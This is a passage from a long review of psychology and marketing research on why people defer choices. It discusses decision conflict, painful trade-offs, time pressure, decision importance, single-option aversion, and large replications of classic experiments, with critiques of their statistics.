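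Study 4 separates the two explanations better, but its measure of similarity is a poor measure of how difficult the trade-offs are. The choice between two holidays can become harder even if they look no more or less similar than before. The strongest evidence against the trade-off explanation is therefore still the finding in studies 1 and 2 that more or larger trade-offs made no difference.

This finding counts against the trade-off view only if bigger trade-offs produce more conflict, which isn't always true. Scholten and Sherman (2006), in *Tradeoffs and Theory*, argue that a bigger trade-off means giving up more but also gives people a better argument for either choice. In one of their examples, a buyer choosing between a phone with 2 hours of talk time that weighs 70 grams and one with 2½ hours that weighs 85 grams has no strong argument for either. If the second phone instead has 5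 hours of talk time and weighs 160 grams, the buyer can make a good case for each.

They had 100 students make 12 choices and measured conflict by the time taken and by ratings of difficulty, confidence and similar things. They predicted that conflict would be highest for middling trade-offs when the two attributes were about equally important, and their results supported this. Dhar's large and small trade-offs might therefore have produced similar amounts of conflict. The students had to choose, though, so the experiments did not measure deferral.

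McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) compared the two ideas directly in *Indecision Modeling*. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and could flip a coin instead. The researchers fitted several models to the answers of the 106 people who used the coin at least once. A model in which people are indecisive when the patients are close in value gave the best predictions for 29 of them. A conflict model, in which people are indecisive unless one patient is better on every feature, gave the best predictions for none.

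This favours closeness over one strict version of conflict, but it doesn't show that closeness is a general explanation. The best model for 22 people was one in which they were indecisive when both patients seemed deserving, and the best for another 30 was a neural network, which doesn't explain why they were indecisive. Flipping a coin also settles who gets the kidney, whereas deferral leaves the decision open.

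Similarity itself may also affect deferral. Kim, Novemsky and Dhar (2013), in *Adding Small Differences can Increase Similarity and Choice*, found that replacing identical features with slightly different ones can make products seem more alike, because people pay more attention to small differences than to shared features. The increased similarity made choosing easier and deferral less likely. In the 1997 studies, options could be similar or very different with no detectable effect on deferral, so closeness in overall attractiveness is probably not the whole explanation.

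Dhar suggests a further test to distinguish the two views, which is to add a third option when people already have two close ones. This creates more trade-offs but barely changes the difference in attractiveness, so the trade-off view predicts more deferral, while Dhar's predicts little change. None of the seven studies included a third option.

### Four answers from each student

Most of the students answered four problems, and Dhar mostly reports tests on the combined answers. If those tests treated each student's four answers as independent, they could considerably overstate the strength of the evidence. A student who dislikes buying on impulse may defer on all four products, so four answers from one student contain less information than one answer each from four students.

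The printed percentages suggest that most of the tests treated each student's answers as independent. In study 6, deferral fell from 44.5% to 29.5%, with 95 students in each group. Counting 380 separate answers per group gives a chi-squared statistic of about 18, close to the 18.7 that Dhar reports. This statistic measures how far the results depart from what chance would produce. Counting one answer per student would give about 4.6, which is still above the usual significance threshold of 3.84 but is much weaker evidence.

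If ρ is the correlation between one student's answers, the corrected statistic is roughly the reported one divided by 1 + 3ρ. Dhar reports 6.7 for the main result of study 1, which falls below the significance threshold if ρ is more than about 0.25. A correlation that high is quite possible. The main effects in studies 4, 5 and 6 stay above the threshold even if ρ is 1, meaning that a student's four answers carry no more information than one. These studies are therefore stronger statistically as well as in design. The one-versus-two-option result is more fragile, and the large replications in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* have since cast doubt on it.

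The contrast between studies 6 and 7 also depends on whether each student's answers are independent. Pricing reduced deferral by 12 points more in study 6 than in study 7. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is about 3 to 21 points. If they amount to only one answer per student, it is about −6 to 30 points, which includes no difference.

Some smaller details are inconsistent. The table for study 1 gives one group 58 students, although the text says that every group had between 45 and 50 and that the total was 190. A group of 49 would fit both the range and the total. The same table marks the rise in deferral for the speakers as significant at the 5% level, but a 12-point difference between groups of this size gives a chi-squared of only about 1.5.

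Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025) also warn in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* that averaging over products can hide confounds, because a flaw in one item is hard to see in the average. In study 5, the second option raised deferral by 30 points for college courses but only 8 for Friday nights, where the no-choice option was an evening of coursework. These two increases probably don't measure the same thing.

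All the purchases were imaginary, as in the CD player study. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, used real goods and charged a small fee for deferring. They found that when people who were free to defer did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of people who had to choose every time. This fits the idea that people defer when they are unsure what they want, though it doesn't show that closeness in value makes them unsure.

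Dhar's no-choice responses also mix rejection with deferral, which *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* describes as common in consumer studies. A student in study 4 who chose to look for other holidays might have been torn between the two destinations or disliked both.

The participants were all students, and many had probably never bought binoculars or a laptop. Study 6 gives reason to expect weaker effects among experienced buyers, because someone who buys office equipment every month already knows roughly what an extra feature is worth.

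## Laboratory experiments on other causes of deferral

In Dhar's later studies, how often people deferred a choice between the same two products depended on what they did before choosing. Deferral therefore depends on more than the options themselves, and other researchers have tested other causes. They have varied how painful the trade-off is, how much time people have, how much is at stake and how the question is put. Anderson's *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003), a review of this wider field, treats choice deferral as one of four ways of avoiding a decision, and attributes all four to a mixture of calculation and emotion.

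### Painful trade-offs

A car buyer may have to decide how much safety to trade for other benefits, and may not want to think about it. In *Choosing to avoid* (1998), the consumer researcher Mary Frances Luce tested whether people keep the status quo to avoid thinking about such trade-offs.

Participants imagined choosing among four cars, each good in some respects and poor in others. The attributes included the chance of surviving an accident and the pollution caused for some participants, and routine handling and the sound system for others. People in a pretest had rated survival and handling about equally important. They had rated pollution and sound systems lower, but also about equal to each other. The two versions should therefore have differed in how upsetting they were, but not much in how important the attributes were.

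One group simply chose a car. Another group imagined that they had already tentatively picked one of the four, and that the other three had only now become available. They could switch without losing a deposit. Luce, in *Decision Making as Coping* (2005), gives the results for that car, along with ratings of negative emotion on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Attributes | Chose the car, no earlier pick | Chose the car as their earlier pick | Emotion, no earlier pick | Emotion, earlier pick |
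|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling, sound system | 43% | 55% | 1.76 | 1.71 |
| Survival, pollution | 43% | 87% | 2.53 | 1.79 |

Calling the car an earlier pick raised its share by 12 points in the milder version, a statistically insignificant increase, and by 44 points in the upsetting one. The label gave no information about the car, so it should not have affected a value maximizer's choice in either version.

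Participants rated their emotions after choosing, so the low rating of 1.79 might reflect relief at having chosen. Luce therefore ran a second experiment that measured emotion while people first read about the attributes, before any car had the label. Those who felt worse at that stage were more likely to keep the labelled car later. Luce also found that people who kept it took longer to decide, which is evidence against the idea that they kept it to save effort.

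Dhar's explanation could still account for some of this. Few people have ever had to work out how much extra pollution a safer car is worth, so the upsetting attributes may also have made them less sure which car they preferred. The equal shares of 43% don't rule this out, because a car can be just as popular among people who are unsure. A buyer who keeps the labelled car still gets a car, so the experiment tests whether people stick with the status quo and provides little evidence about waiting or searching.

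*Attention, Attitudes and Action* (2016), however, found that fear unrelated to the decision made people less likely to defer. So if negative emotion affects deferral, its source seems to matter. Keeping the old car lets someone avoid an unpleasant question about safety, but it doesn't relieve a fear that came from somewhere else.

### Features that both options share

Dhar and Steven Sherman, in *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice* (1996), started from the observation that people comparing two options tend to ignore the features the options share. They varied whether the good features or the bad ones were shared, and found that people deferred more often when the options had the same good features but different bad ones.

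An example with made-up values shows why this is hard for the standard theory to explain. Apartment A is sunny and quiet, but small and far from work. Apartment B is also small and far from work, but has a garden and a new kitchen. Apartment C is sunny and quiet like A, but damp and on a noisy staircase. Suppose that each good feature adds 3 to an apartment's value and each fault subtracts 2. Then all three apartments are worth 2, and anyone whose current apartment is worth 0 should move, whichever pair they see. But A and B differ only in their good features, while A and C differ only in their faults.

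Closeness in value can't explain a difference between these pairs, because the options in each are exactly equal. Dhar's later account would need an extra assumption about which features people notice to explain it.

The way an experimenter asks the question may affect what people notice. Most deferral studies list the no-choice option alongside the products, so the task is mainly to pick a product. In *To buy or not to buy*, Dhar and Nowlis (2004) had some people decide whether to buy before choosing a product. They argued that this leads people to judge each product as a whole. For these people, deferral depended more on whether the products' shared features were good or bad, and on information about what was usual for that type of product.

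In the apartment example, asking "Do you want to move?" first would make people consider the sun and the quiet again when A is offered with C, which should reduce deferral. When A is offered with B, the same question would draw attention to the small rooms and the long journey, which should increase deferral. Asking people whether they want any option before asking which one they prefer could therefore reduce or increase deferral, and two experiments with identical products could get different results if the no-choice option appeared at different points.

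### Less time, and the difference between later and never

Dhar and Nowlis, in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Consumer Choice Deferral* (1999), found that people under time pressure were less likely to defer a choice, but only when decision conflict was high.

A likely reason is that people in a hurry compare less. Someone with a few seconds to choose between two cameras may look at price and take the cheaper one without considering the features that favour the other. This would fit Dhar's finding that people deferred more after rating every feature of two holidays. As in Dhar's pricing studies, though, people defer easy choices less often to begin with, so time pressure can reduce deferral less.

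Shoppers can also be short of time because an offer is about to end. Berens and Funke (2020) varied this kind of time pressure in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*. They also separated postponing from rejecting by letting participants take either option, decide later, or choose neither.

Each of the 312 participants, nearly all students, read eight versions of one of four situations: choosing a seminar, an internship, a student apartment or what to do on a Saturday evening. The versions differed in whether both options were attractive, whether information was missing, and how soon the matter would be settled. In the Saturday situation, the options were a family party and an old friend's birthday, and the evening was either tomorrow or a month away.

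| Version | Decided to choose later | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 24% | 20% |
| Little time | 2% | 17% |
| Both options attractive | 12.5% | 1% |
| Both options unattractive | 13% | 36% |

Postponing depended almost entirely on time, and refusing on whether the options were any good. People who found a choice difficult were more likely to postpone it, and chronically indecisive people were slightly more likely to postpone, but neither group was more likely to refuse.

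Some of this result was to be expected, since a person with two parties tomorrow night can hardly wait a few weeks to decide between them. The students also saw all eight versions with the changed words underlined, which must have made it fairly clear what the study was about. But it is still informative that attractiveness had almost no effect on postponing. If the students had been given a single response for "neither", the 35-point increase in refusals would have looked like deferral.

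Participants also rated how satisfied they were with what they had done, from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 70 after choosing, 73 after refusing and 55 after postponing. When both options were unattractive, they averaged 74 after refusing and 59 after choosing. People who postpone may be less satisfied because they still have to decide, but the doubts that made them postpone could also have lowered their ratings.

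### Important decisions

People might also defer a decision because it is important. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven online experiments that tested this. In the first, participants could join a stable retirement plan that seemed to fit their needs, or look at other plans on a website and decide later. Some participants read that the decision would affect 80% of their retirement income, and others read that it would affect 3%.

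| What made the decision more important | Participants | Deferred, less important | Deferred, more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan affects 80% of retirement income, not 3% | 200 | 69% | 87% |
| The same, with freedom to switch or quit at any time | 302 | 65% | 79% |
| Laptop is not returnable, instead of having a six-month trial | 305 | 21% | 33% |
| Course has a huge effect on career, not almost none | 323 | 13% | 25% |
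| Apartment is for two years, not two months | 603 | 49% | 66% |
| The same, with a higher rent for the second apartment | 607 | 54% | 69% |
| The same, with one apartment better in both respects | 300 | 40% | 46% |

Weitzman's theory of search predicts the first result. If a better plan would add 5% to the income it affects, finding it raises total retirement income by 4% in one group and by 0.15% in the other, so the first group has much more reason to look for it. The laptop experiment is open to a similar objection. A laptop with a six-month trial is a better offer than one the buyer can never return, which is a good reason to buy it sooner.

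Participants in the other experiments had less reason to defer. Someone who can leave a plan at any time could join today and keep looking while the savings build up. In the course experiment, Krijnen and colleagues told participants that there were no other courses and no further information, and that all the courses started in twelve months. Some participants would also lose a $20 discount if they waited until the next month. Of those, 17% deferred, compared with 21% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

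The experiments show that people defer important decisions more often, including when they can't learn anything by waiting. Krijnen and colleagues conclude that people treat importance as a cue that a decision should take time. The experiments don't show that the extra thinking would be wasted. A month to think could be worth $20 to someone who believes that the course will shape their whole career, even if no new facts turn up. Krijnen and colleagues accept that taking more time over important decisions is often sensible.

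The idea that importance makes people defer can still surprise people who design pension schemes. Krijnen and colleagues asked 100 people what would happen if a financial expert explained the importance of saving to a company's employees. Seventy-five expected more employees to enrol, and nobody expected fewer. If the idea is right, such a talk could reduce enrolment, although none of the seven experiments tested one.

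Krijnen and colleagues treat the last experiment in the table as an exception. In that experiment, one apartment was both cheaper and better located, and the longer lease raised deferral by only 6 points, which was not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 17 points, which includes the increases of 13 and 9 points that the longer lease produced when people had to trade rent against location. A dominant option may well cancel the effect of importance, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

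Berens and Funke found no link between how important students considered a situation and how often they postponed the decision. This is weak evidence against Krijnen and colleagues, because the vignette study did not vary importance and each student rated it only once, after all eight versions.

### When a second option makes people readier to choose

Two of the apartment experiments also varied the number of options. Some participants saw one apartment at $780 a month, which they were told to consider a very good price. Others saw the same apartment and a slightly better located one, at $820 in one experiment and $840 in the other. If decision conflict makes people defer, more of the second group should have waited to learn about other apartments. Fewer did:

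| Lease and rent of second apartment | Deferred with one apartment | Deferred with two |
|---|---|---|
| Two months, $820 | 58% | 40% |
| Two years, $820 | 78% | 53% |
| Two months, $840 | 57% | 51% |
| Two years, $840 | 78% | 60% |

Across both leases, the second apartment reduced deferral by 21 points in the first experiment and by 12 in the other. This result alone is compatible with regularity, because some people may have wanted the better location.

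Mochon (2013), in *Single-Option Aversion*, found that a product can sell better next to a competitor than alone, which violates regularity. The paper's title refers to a reluctance to choose an option when it is the only one on offer, which Mochon attributes to a stronger desire to search. In one experiment, people considered a Sony DVD player, a Philips one, or both. According to the marketing firm Convertize's *Single-option Aversion definition*, 9% chose the Sony when it was the only player and 32% chose it when the Philips was there too.

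Adding the Philips won customers for the Sony, but Mochon's further experiments suggest that information from the added options, such as reassurance that the Sony was good value, is not the cause. People who began with one option were also more likely to keep searching even after others appeared, according to *Why are consumers less likely to buy a product when it's the only option?* (2013), a University of Chicago news release.

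Adding a second good product made people defer more in Tversky and Shafir's experiment and less in Mochon's. Both results violate regularity, because the added product increased the share of people choosing an existing option, which was the no-choice option in the first experiment and the Sony in the second. Both effects could be real. A second product could make some people hesitate and give others the comparison they wanted, and an experiment would measure only the net effect.

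That balance may depend on how many people would buy when shown only one option. With the pens, the CD players, and Dhar's answering machines and cassettes, between 18% and 42% of people deferred when they saw one option, and adding a second raised the figure. About two thirds deferred when shown a single apartment, and only 9% bought the Sony DVD player when it was the only option. In both cases, a second option lowered deferral. The more people would buy a single option, the more buyers a second one can make hesitate and the fewer doubters it can persuade.

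This is only a guess, because it rests on a pattern across a handful of studies that also differ in products, participants and wording. Chance could produce part of the pattern, since if a group shown one option happens to defer unusually little, any second group will look hesitant by comparison.

Mochon found that the desire to search is critical. An experimenter could test this more directly by telling half the participants that they have already visited every shop in town, and the other half that this is their first stop. Single-option aversion should then appear mainly in the second group, and any effect of conflict should be easier to see in the first. Replacing further search with a fixed sum of money, as in the pen study, should work much like telling participants they have visited every shop. But the wording of the no-choice option can't be all that matters, because Dhar's students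 were free to look for other brands and a second answering machine still made them defer more.

How much the options differ in attractiveness probably matters too. When Krijnen and colleagues raised the second rent from $820 to $840 to make the choice harder, deferral fell by 12 points instead of 21. A smaller fall is what one would expect if conflict counteracted single-option aversion. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two falls runs from about −2 to 20 points, and the falls come from separate experiments.

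Single-option aversion may also explain why the inferior Aiwa reduced waiting by 10 points in the CD player study. Tversky and Shafir argue that the bad Aiwa gave people a reason to buy the Sony. It may instead have given them something to compare the Sony with, so they no longer felt the need to look elsewhere.

### Taking several options, or none yet

If choosing is hard because people have to give something up, it should be easier when they can keep more than one option. Dhar's student participants deferred less when they could buy both products, but that may be because two products are worth more than one. Leng, Frömer and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual inclusivity improves decision-making by smoothing out choice's competitive edge*, avoided this problem by looking only at the first choice.

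In their first study, 82 people saw sets of four consumer products and always had to pick their favourite first. In half the trials, they could take only that product. In the other half, they knew beforehand that they could then take as many of the remaining products as they liked. The first choice took an average of 2.57 seconds in these trials, compared with 2.87 seconds in the others. People picked the product they had earlier rated highest 47% of the time when they could take more and 49% when they couldn't, so they were not just choosing at random to get to the next item. Their average rating of how conflicted they had felt was also lower when they could take more, at 2.15 compared with 2.61.

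The relief was greatest when all four products were good. In a second study, 98 people started with a set of products and removed the one they least wanted. Being allowed to remove more also reduced conflict, but only slightly on average (from 2.25 to 2.17). Here the reduction was greatest when the products were poor. Together, the results suggest that people feel torn when they have to give up something they want or keep something they don't.

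Leng and colleagues also compared this with setting tighter deadlines, which made choices more efficient too but did not make people feel less conflicted. In a computer model in which evidence for each product builds up while holding back evidence for the others, weakening that competition reproduced the results, but lowering the amount of evidence needed for a choice did not.

These studies did not measure deferral, because participants always had to take or remove at least one product. Participants also rated their conflict after making all the choices, when they looked at each set again. The studies make it more plausible that exclusive choices are unpleasant because they are exclusive, but they don't show whether that unpleasantness is enough to make people put off choosing.

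Costa-Gomes and colleagues let some people put off choosing at a cost and made others choose every time. The goods were five headsets with similar prices and different features, which the experimenters combined into every possible set of two to five. One in four participants won the headset they finally chose from a randomly selected set. Winners who had deferred on that set lost £1 of a £7 payment in the first experiment and 50p of £8 in the second. Winners who had chosen a headset and then changed their minds lost £4 or £6.

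People in the first experiment could try on the headsets before the final choice, so deferring might have been a sensible way to learn more. In the second experiment they could learn nothing new, but about as many people deferred. Across both experiments, 35% of those who could defer did so at least once, typically on nearly half the sets.

To measure consistency, Costa-Gomes and colleagues looked for cycles, such as choosing the first headset over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. Of the people who had to choose every time, 57% had no cycles, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments.

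People who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjusted for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who passed the same test. This left 57% for forced choice and 63% for optional choice, so the advantage of optional choice fell from 14 points to about 6.

Excluding some participants may also have made the optional group look more consistent in the first experiment. Some sets had only one headset, and the researchers excluded 58 people who had deferred on one of these. Deferring there made no sense, because the person would end up with the same headset and pay £1 for the delay. Some of the 58 may have felt something like single-option aversion, and others had probably misunderstood the rules. But people who had to choose every time could not make this mistake, so equally confused participants would have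 stayed in the forced group and lowered its consistency. The second experiment had no single-headset sets and found a similar gap, of 13 points, though with only 121 people that could be chance.

The difference came mainly from people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire at the end. In the most indecisive third, 46% made choices free of cycles when they had to choose every time, and 76% did when they could defer. In the most decisive third, the figures were 69% and 71%. Making an indecisive person choose may therefore well produce a decision that contradicts their other choices.

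## Large replications of the classic effects

Most of the classic experiments on deferral had a few dozen people in each group. In July 2023 the marketing researchers Ioannis Evangelidis, Jonathan Levav and Itamar Simonson published a much bigger test in *Management Science*. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reviews the published data and reports 40 new replications. Some were direct, repeating the original study as closely as possible, and others were conceptual, testing the same idea with different materials.

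The results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson conclude that researchers need to do more work before they can show a robust link between deferral and the ways experiments try to create conflict. They don't claim that conflict never makes people defer. Simonson had no obvious motive to argue against the idea, since he had helped Shafir and Tversky develop reason-based choice thirty years earlier.

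### Three comparisons and how many people they need

The replications tested three versions of the claim that conflict makes people defer. The first is that people defer more when they see two conflicting options than when they see only one option. The second is that they defer more when two options conflict than when one dominates the other. The third, from Luce's work on cars, is that they defer more when facing hard trade-offs than easy ones.

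How large an experiment has to be depends on its statistical power, the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Take the CD players, where 34% waited with the Sony alone and 46% with the better Aiwa beside it, and suppose that these are the true rates. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.34 × 0.66 + 0.46 × 0.54) / *n*) = √(0.4728 / *n*)

With 126 people per group, an observed rise of 12 points is only just significant. Chance will push the observed rise below 12 points about half the time, so an experiment of this size would miss the effect as often as it found it. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. To get it, the true rise has to sit another 0.84 standard errors above the significance threshold of 1.96:

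*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4728 / 0.12² ≈ 257.4

So the experiment needs 258 people in each group. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) planned for 198 physicians per group to detect a 14-point difference with 80% power. The formula gives almost the same number, 196, for shares of 43% and 57%.

The same calculation for an original result of each kind gives very different sizes:

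| Comparison | Original result | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Two options or one | 46% waited with the Sony and the better Aiwa, 34% with the Sony alone | 258 |
| Conflict or dominance | 46% waited with the better Aiwa, 24% with the inferior one | 70 |
| Hard or easy trade-offs | 87% kept their earlier pick when the attributes were upsetting, 55% when they were mild | 28 |

The 40 replications averaged about 668 participants each. A study of that size with two equal groups has about 89% power to detect the 12-point rise, and more power to detect the other two effects.

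These figures assume that the small original studies did not exaggerate the effect. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. If a second CD player raised the share of people who waited by only 6 percentage points, an experiment would need about 1,010 people per group. An average-sized replication would detect the rise only about a third of the time, so one failed replication would be weak evidence against the effect. Forty studies are much more informative, because the directions of their results can be combined even when no single study is precise.

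### Which way the results went

*New Insights into the Dynamics of Deferred Decisions* (Evangelidis, 2020), a seminar abstract, describes an earlier stage of the project, with 35 replications and 21,686 participants. People who saw two options that required a trade-off were mostly less likely to defer than people who saw only one of them, which is the opposite of the classic finding. Evangelidis wrote that adding options rarely increases deferral.

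Those 35 studies averaged about 620 people each. If a second attractive option raised deferral from 34% to 46%, about one in a thousand two-group studies of that size would show a fall in deferral. If the true rise were 6 points, about 6% would. Either way, it would be very unlikely for most of the 35 studies to show a fall, as they did, so a second attractive option does not generally make people defer more.

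The standard theory allows deferral to fall when an option is added. Krijnen and colleagues found such a fall in choices between apartments, and deferral also fell among physicians offered extra treatments in the 2025 trial.

By 2023 the project had grown to 40 replications and also covered the comparisons with dominance and with easy trade-offs. The original dominance result arose partly because the inferior Aiwa made people readier to buy. This resembles what marketing researchers call the attraction effect, in which a dominated option makes the option it most resembles more popular. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argue that this effect may occur under narrower conditions than the dozens of published examples suggest. If an inferior Aiwa doesn't make people readier to buy the Sony, the gap between conflict and dominance would shrink from 22 points to 12,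 even if a good rival made people hesitate as much as before.

Adding a good rival can also hide real hesitation, because the new buyers it attracts offset the people who put off buying. Using a dominated option as the comparison doesn't solve this. Someone who would buy only the better Aiwa waits both when the shop has the Sony alone and when it has the Sony and a poor Aiwa, so they still count as a new buyer when the better Aiwa is offered.

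Dhar's later studies avoid the problem by keeping the options the same, and none of the three comparisons covers them. The replications are therefore strong evidence against the claim that adding a good option usually raises deferral, but they do much less to undermine Dhar's evidence that people defer more when they are unsure which of two options they prefer.

### Reading a set of published p-values

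Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson also reexamined published data, and their paper cites three articles on p-curve analysis, a method that Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced in 2014. The method addresses a problem in any literature: significant results are easier to publish than null ones. Twenty significant experiments might be the successes from twenty-five attempts, or they might be the 5% of four hundred attempts that reached significance by chance when no effect exists, with the other 380 unpublished.

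A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. P-curve analysis examines the distribution of only the significant p-values, those below 0.05. If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones should be below 0.01 and another fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effect is real and the studies have 80% power, about 74% should be below 0.01 and only about 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. Values bunched just under 0.05 suggest that researchers tried several analyses and stopped when one gave a significant result.

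The pen study has a p-value of about 0.01, as does the main result of Dhar's first study, calculated from its chi-squared statistic of 6.7. We can't conclude much from two p-values near 0.01, because a p-curve needs a good many independent results.

P-curves also require accurate p-values, and Dhar's may be too low because most students gave four answers, which may be correlated. A correlation of 0.2 between one student's answers would raise the first study's p-value from 0.01 to 0.04. That would move the study from the end of the curve that suggests a real effect to the end that suggests none, so a p-curve built from the published tests could overstate the evidence for an effect.

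The choice of studies also matters. Dhar's experiment on pricing features has a reported p-value of roughly 0.00002. Combining a few results like that with the comparisons of one option with two will make the whole set seem to contain a real effect, though perhaps not the one that interests the reader.

### Which products lose buyers to the no-choice option

In 2003 Dhar and Simonson took up the related question of which products people stop choosing when they are free to choose nothing. If every product loses the same fraction of its buyers, an experiment that forces people to choose still measures the products' relative popularity correctly. Dhar and Simonson proposed that two kinds of product often lose a larger fraction than the rest, so forced choices would give a distorted picture of demand.

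A compromise option lies between the other options on offer. Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) found that brands tend to gain share when they become the compromise. An all-average option is middling on every attribute. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) explains that, unlike a compromise, an all-average option is defined by a standard relatively independent of the other options on offer. A laptop of ordinary weight with an ordinary screen is all-average even if it is the only one in the shop.

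Suppose shoppers must choose one of three laptops, and 25% take the light one, 50% the middle one and 25% the large one. Then the shop lets them leave without buying, and 20% do. If those who leave would have split between the laptops in the same proportions, the shares of all shoppers become 20%, 40% and 20%, and the middle laptop still has half of the sales. If most of them would have taken the middle one, the shares might be 23%, 34% and 23%, and the middle laptop has only 42.5% of the sales.

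The reason to expect the second pattern is that people who can't decide are comfortable choosing a compromise, but more comfortable waiting if they're allowed to. Later researchers treated this idea as a finding. *The Impact of Consumers' Choice Deferral Behavior on Their Intertemporal Choice Preference*, for instance, cites research showing that a deferral option significantly weakens the compromise effect among people with no definite preference.

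Evangelidis's commentary, *A Reexamination of the Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, also reports nine well-powered, preregistered replications of these studies. They supported only some of Dhar and Simonson's hypotheses, and the no-choice option did not systematically take share from particular products.

This removes some indirect support for the conflict explanation. If undecided people were the ones who deferred, and they would otherwise have picked the middle option, that option should have lost the most share. The result roughly matches the multinomial logit model, in which every option loses share proportionally. But "not systematically" could also describe a no-choice option that takes more share from the middle product in one study and from an extreme one in the next. Evangelidis thinks it is still unclear when the earlier effects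 occur reliably.

### Could the replications have missed a real effect?

A defender of the original findings has several possible replies, and some of them are much easier to check than others.

The products may have changed since the original studies. Shafir has made this argument about another of his findings, that choosing one of two options and rejecting one of them are often not mirror images. In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) recount that the original 1993 problems ranged from parental custody to ice cream, and that Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated some of them in 2021 with the same attributes but did not get the same results. Shafir and Cheek argue that several of those attributes had changed over three decades, so that something attractive in 1993 might now put people off, or the reverse.

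The same argument could easily apply to a CD player. If 80% of people today would turn down the Sony on its own, adding the Aiwa could make only the other 20% hesitate, but it might win over some of the 80%. Deferral would then probably fall, which would be little evidence about how people chose in 1992. The argument is weaker for gambles, which have lost value only through inflation, and it doesn't explain why conceptual replications with different materials would fail.

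Anyone can use the data that Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson released with their paper to check whether adding a second option raised deferral in the studies where most people were happy to take the first. That would largely settle the question, and would also test the guess that a second option increases deferral when the first sells well alone. To keep chance from producing that pattern, an analyst could split the single-option group in half, using one half to measure how well the option sells alone and the other to calculate the effect of adding a rival.

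Simonsohn and colleagues propose that future studies choose materials by a systematic, repeatable procedure instead of by hand, and plot the result for each item. If a study used fifty pairs of current products chosen this way, neither side could claim that the other had picked pairs that suited its position.

Another reply is that participants in large samples, particularly online ones, may not pay attention. Random clicking adds noise, and it also makes a second product appear to reduce deferral. Someone who clicks at random defers half the time when the screen shows one product and a no-choice option, but only a third of the time when a second product is added.

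If the true rates are 34% and 46% and a fifth of participants click at random, this bias changes the observed rates to about 37% and 43.5%, which reduces the rise from 12 points to about 6. The rise would disappear if about 42% clicked at random, and would become a fall if more did. For comparison, checks for speed and attention removed 11% of the physicians in the trial by Altinger and colleagues. Careless participants could therefore hide part of an effect, but they are unlikely to have turned a 12-point rise into a fall.

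The comparison between conflict and dominance has no such bias, because both groups see two products. If a fifth of the participants clicked at random, the 22-point gap would still be almost 18 points. If inattention were the main problem, the dominance effect should therefore have replicated better than the effect of adding an option. The posted data can be used to check this.

Hypothetical stakes can't easily explain a failed direct replication of the CD player study, since nobody in the original bought anything either. They matter more for whether any of these results, old or new, apply to real purchases. Experiments with real money can help, although the incentives are sometimes smaller than they look. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people faced 75 choices between lotteries and could answer each with "I'm not choosing now". At the end,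 the experimenters picked one of the 75 at random and played out the chosen lottery for money. Anyone who had deferred that choice had to make it then, from the same menu, and lost half a euro or half a pound from the prize.

Deferring gave these participants no new lotteries to choose from, so someone with fixed values should never have done it. But only one problem in 75 counted, so each deferral cost less than a cent or a penny on average, a small price for skipping a tiresome decision. The pen study had more direct stakes, so repeating it with several hundred people per group would be more informative about real choices than another study of an imaginary sale.

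The hardest reply to assess is that the experiments failed to put people in conflict. Two products can sell equally well without anyone being torn between them. In the CD player study, 27% chose each machine. Most people may have found the two about equally good, or half the buyers may have been sure they wanted a cheap player and the other half a sophisticated one. The theory would predict much hesitation only in the first case. Experimenters can check by asking a separate group how hard the choice is before they decide.

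When a direct replication uses the original materials, however, saying that they create no conflict leaves the original result unexplained. The same two products may have divided people in 1992 and no longer do, but that is the same as the reply about changed products. And if researchers can tell that a pair creates conflict only by seeing whether people defer, the theory makes no prediction. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson's conclusion is about experimental manipulations of conflict, so it already allows that better manipulations might work. The reply doesn't defend the practical claim that adding a good option makes people put off choosing, because anyone can add an option without knowing how torn people feel.

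In a newer laboratory study, *Decide To Defer*, Su (2023) found that people deferred more when the options were similar to one another and when they were low in value, and that average value was the strongest predictor. People also differed a lot. Of the 45 participants Su classified, 28 deferred on fewer than about a fifth of their choices, so an experiment that takes one answer from each person may average over many people who rarely defer.

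Oberbauer, Su and colleagues compare two explanations for deferral in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Choice Deferral* (2026). The first is that people start choosing, can't single out the best option and stop without deciding. The second is that they judge the whole set and defer if its overall value is too low. If the second explanation is right, adding a better option to a mediocre one should make people more willing to choose, even if the two are hard to compare.

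## Formal models of why people defer

Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, lists three reasons people may defer: they can't decide between the options, they find all of them unattractive, or there are too many. When these reasons are stated only in words, one of them will fit almost any result. Formal models are easier to test because they predict how often people will defer when offered one laptop, two good ones, or a good one and a poor one.

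### Running out of time

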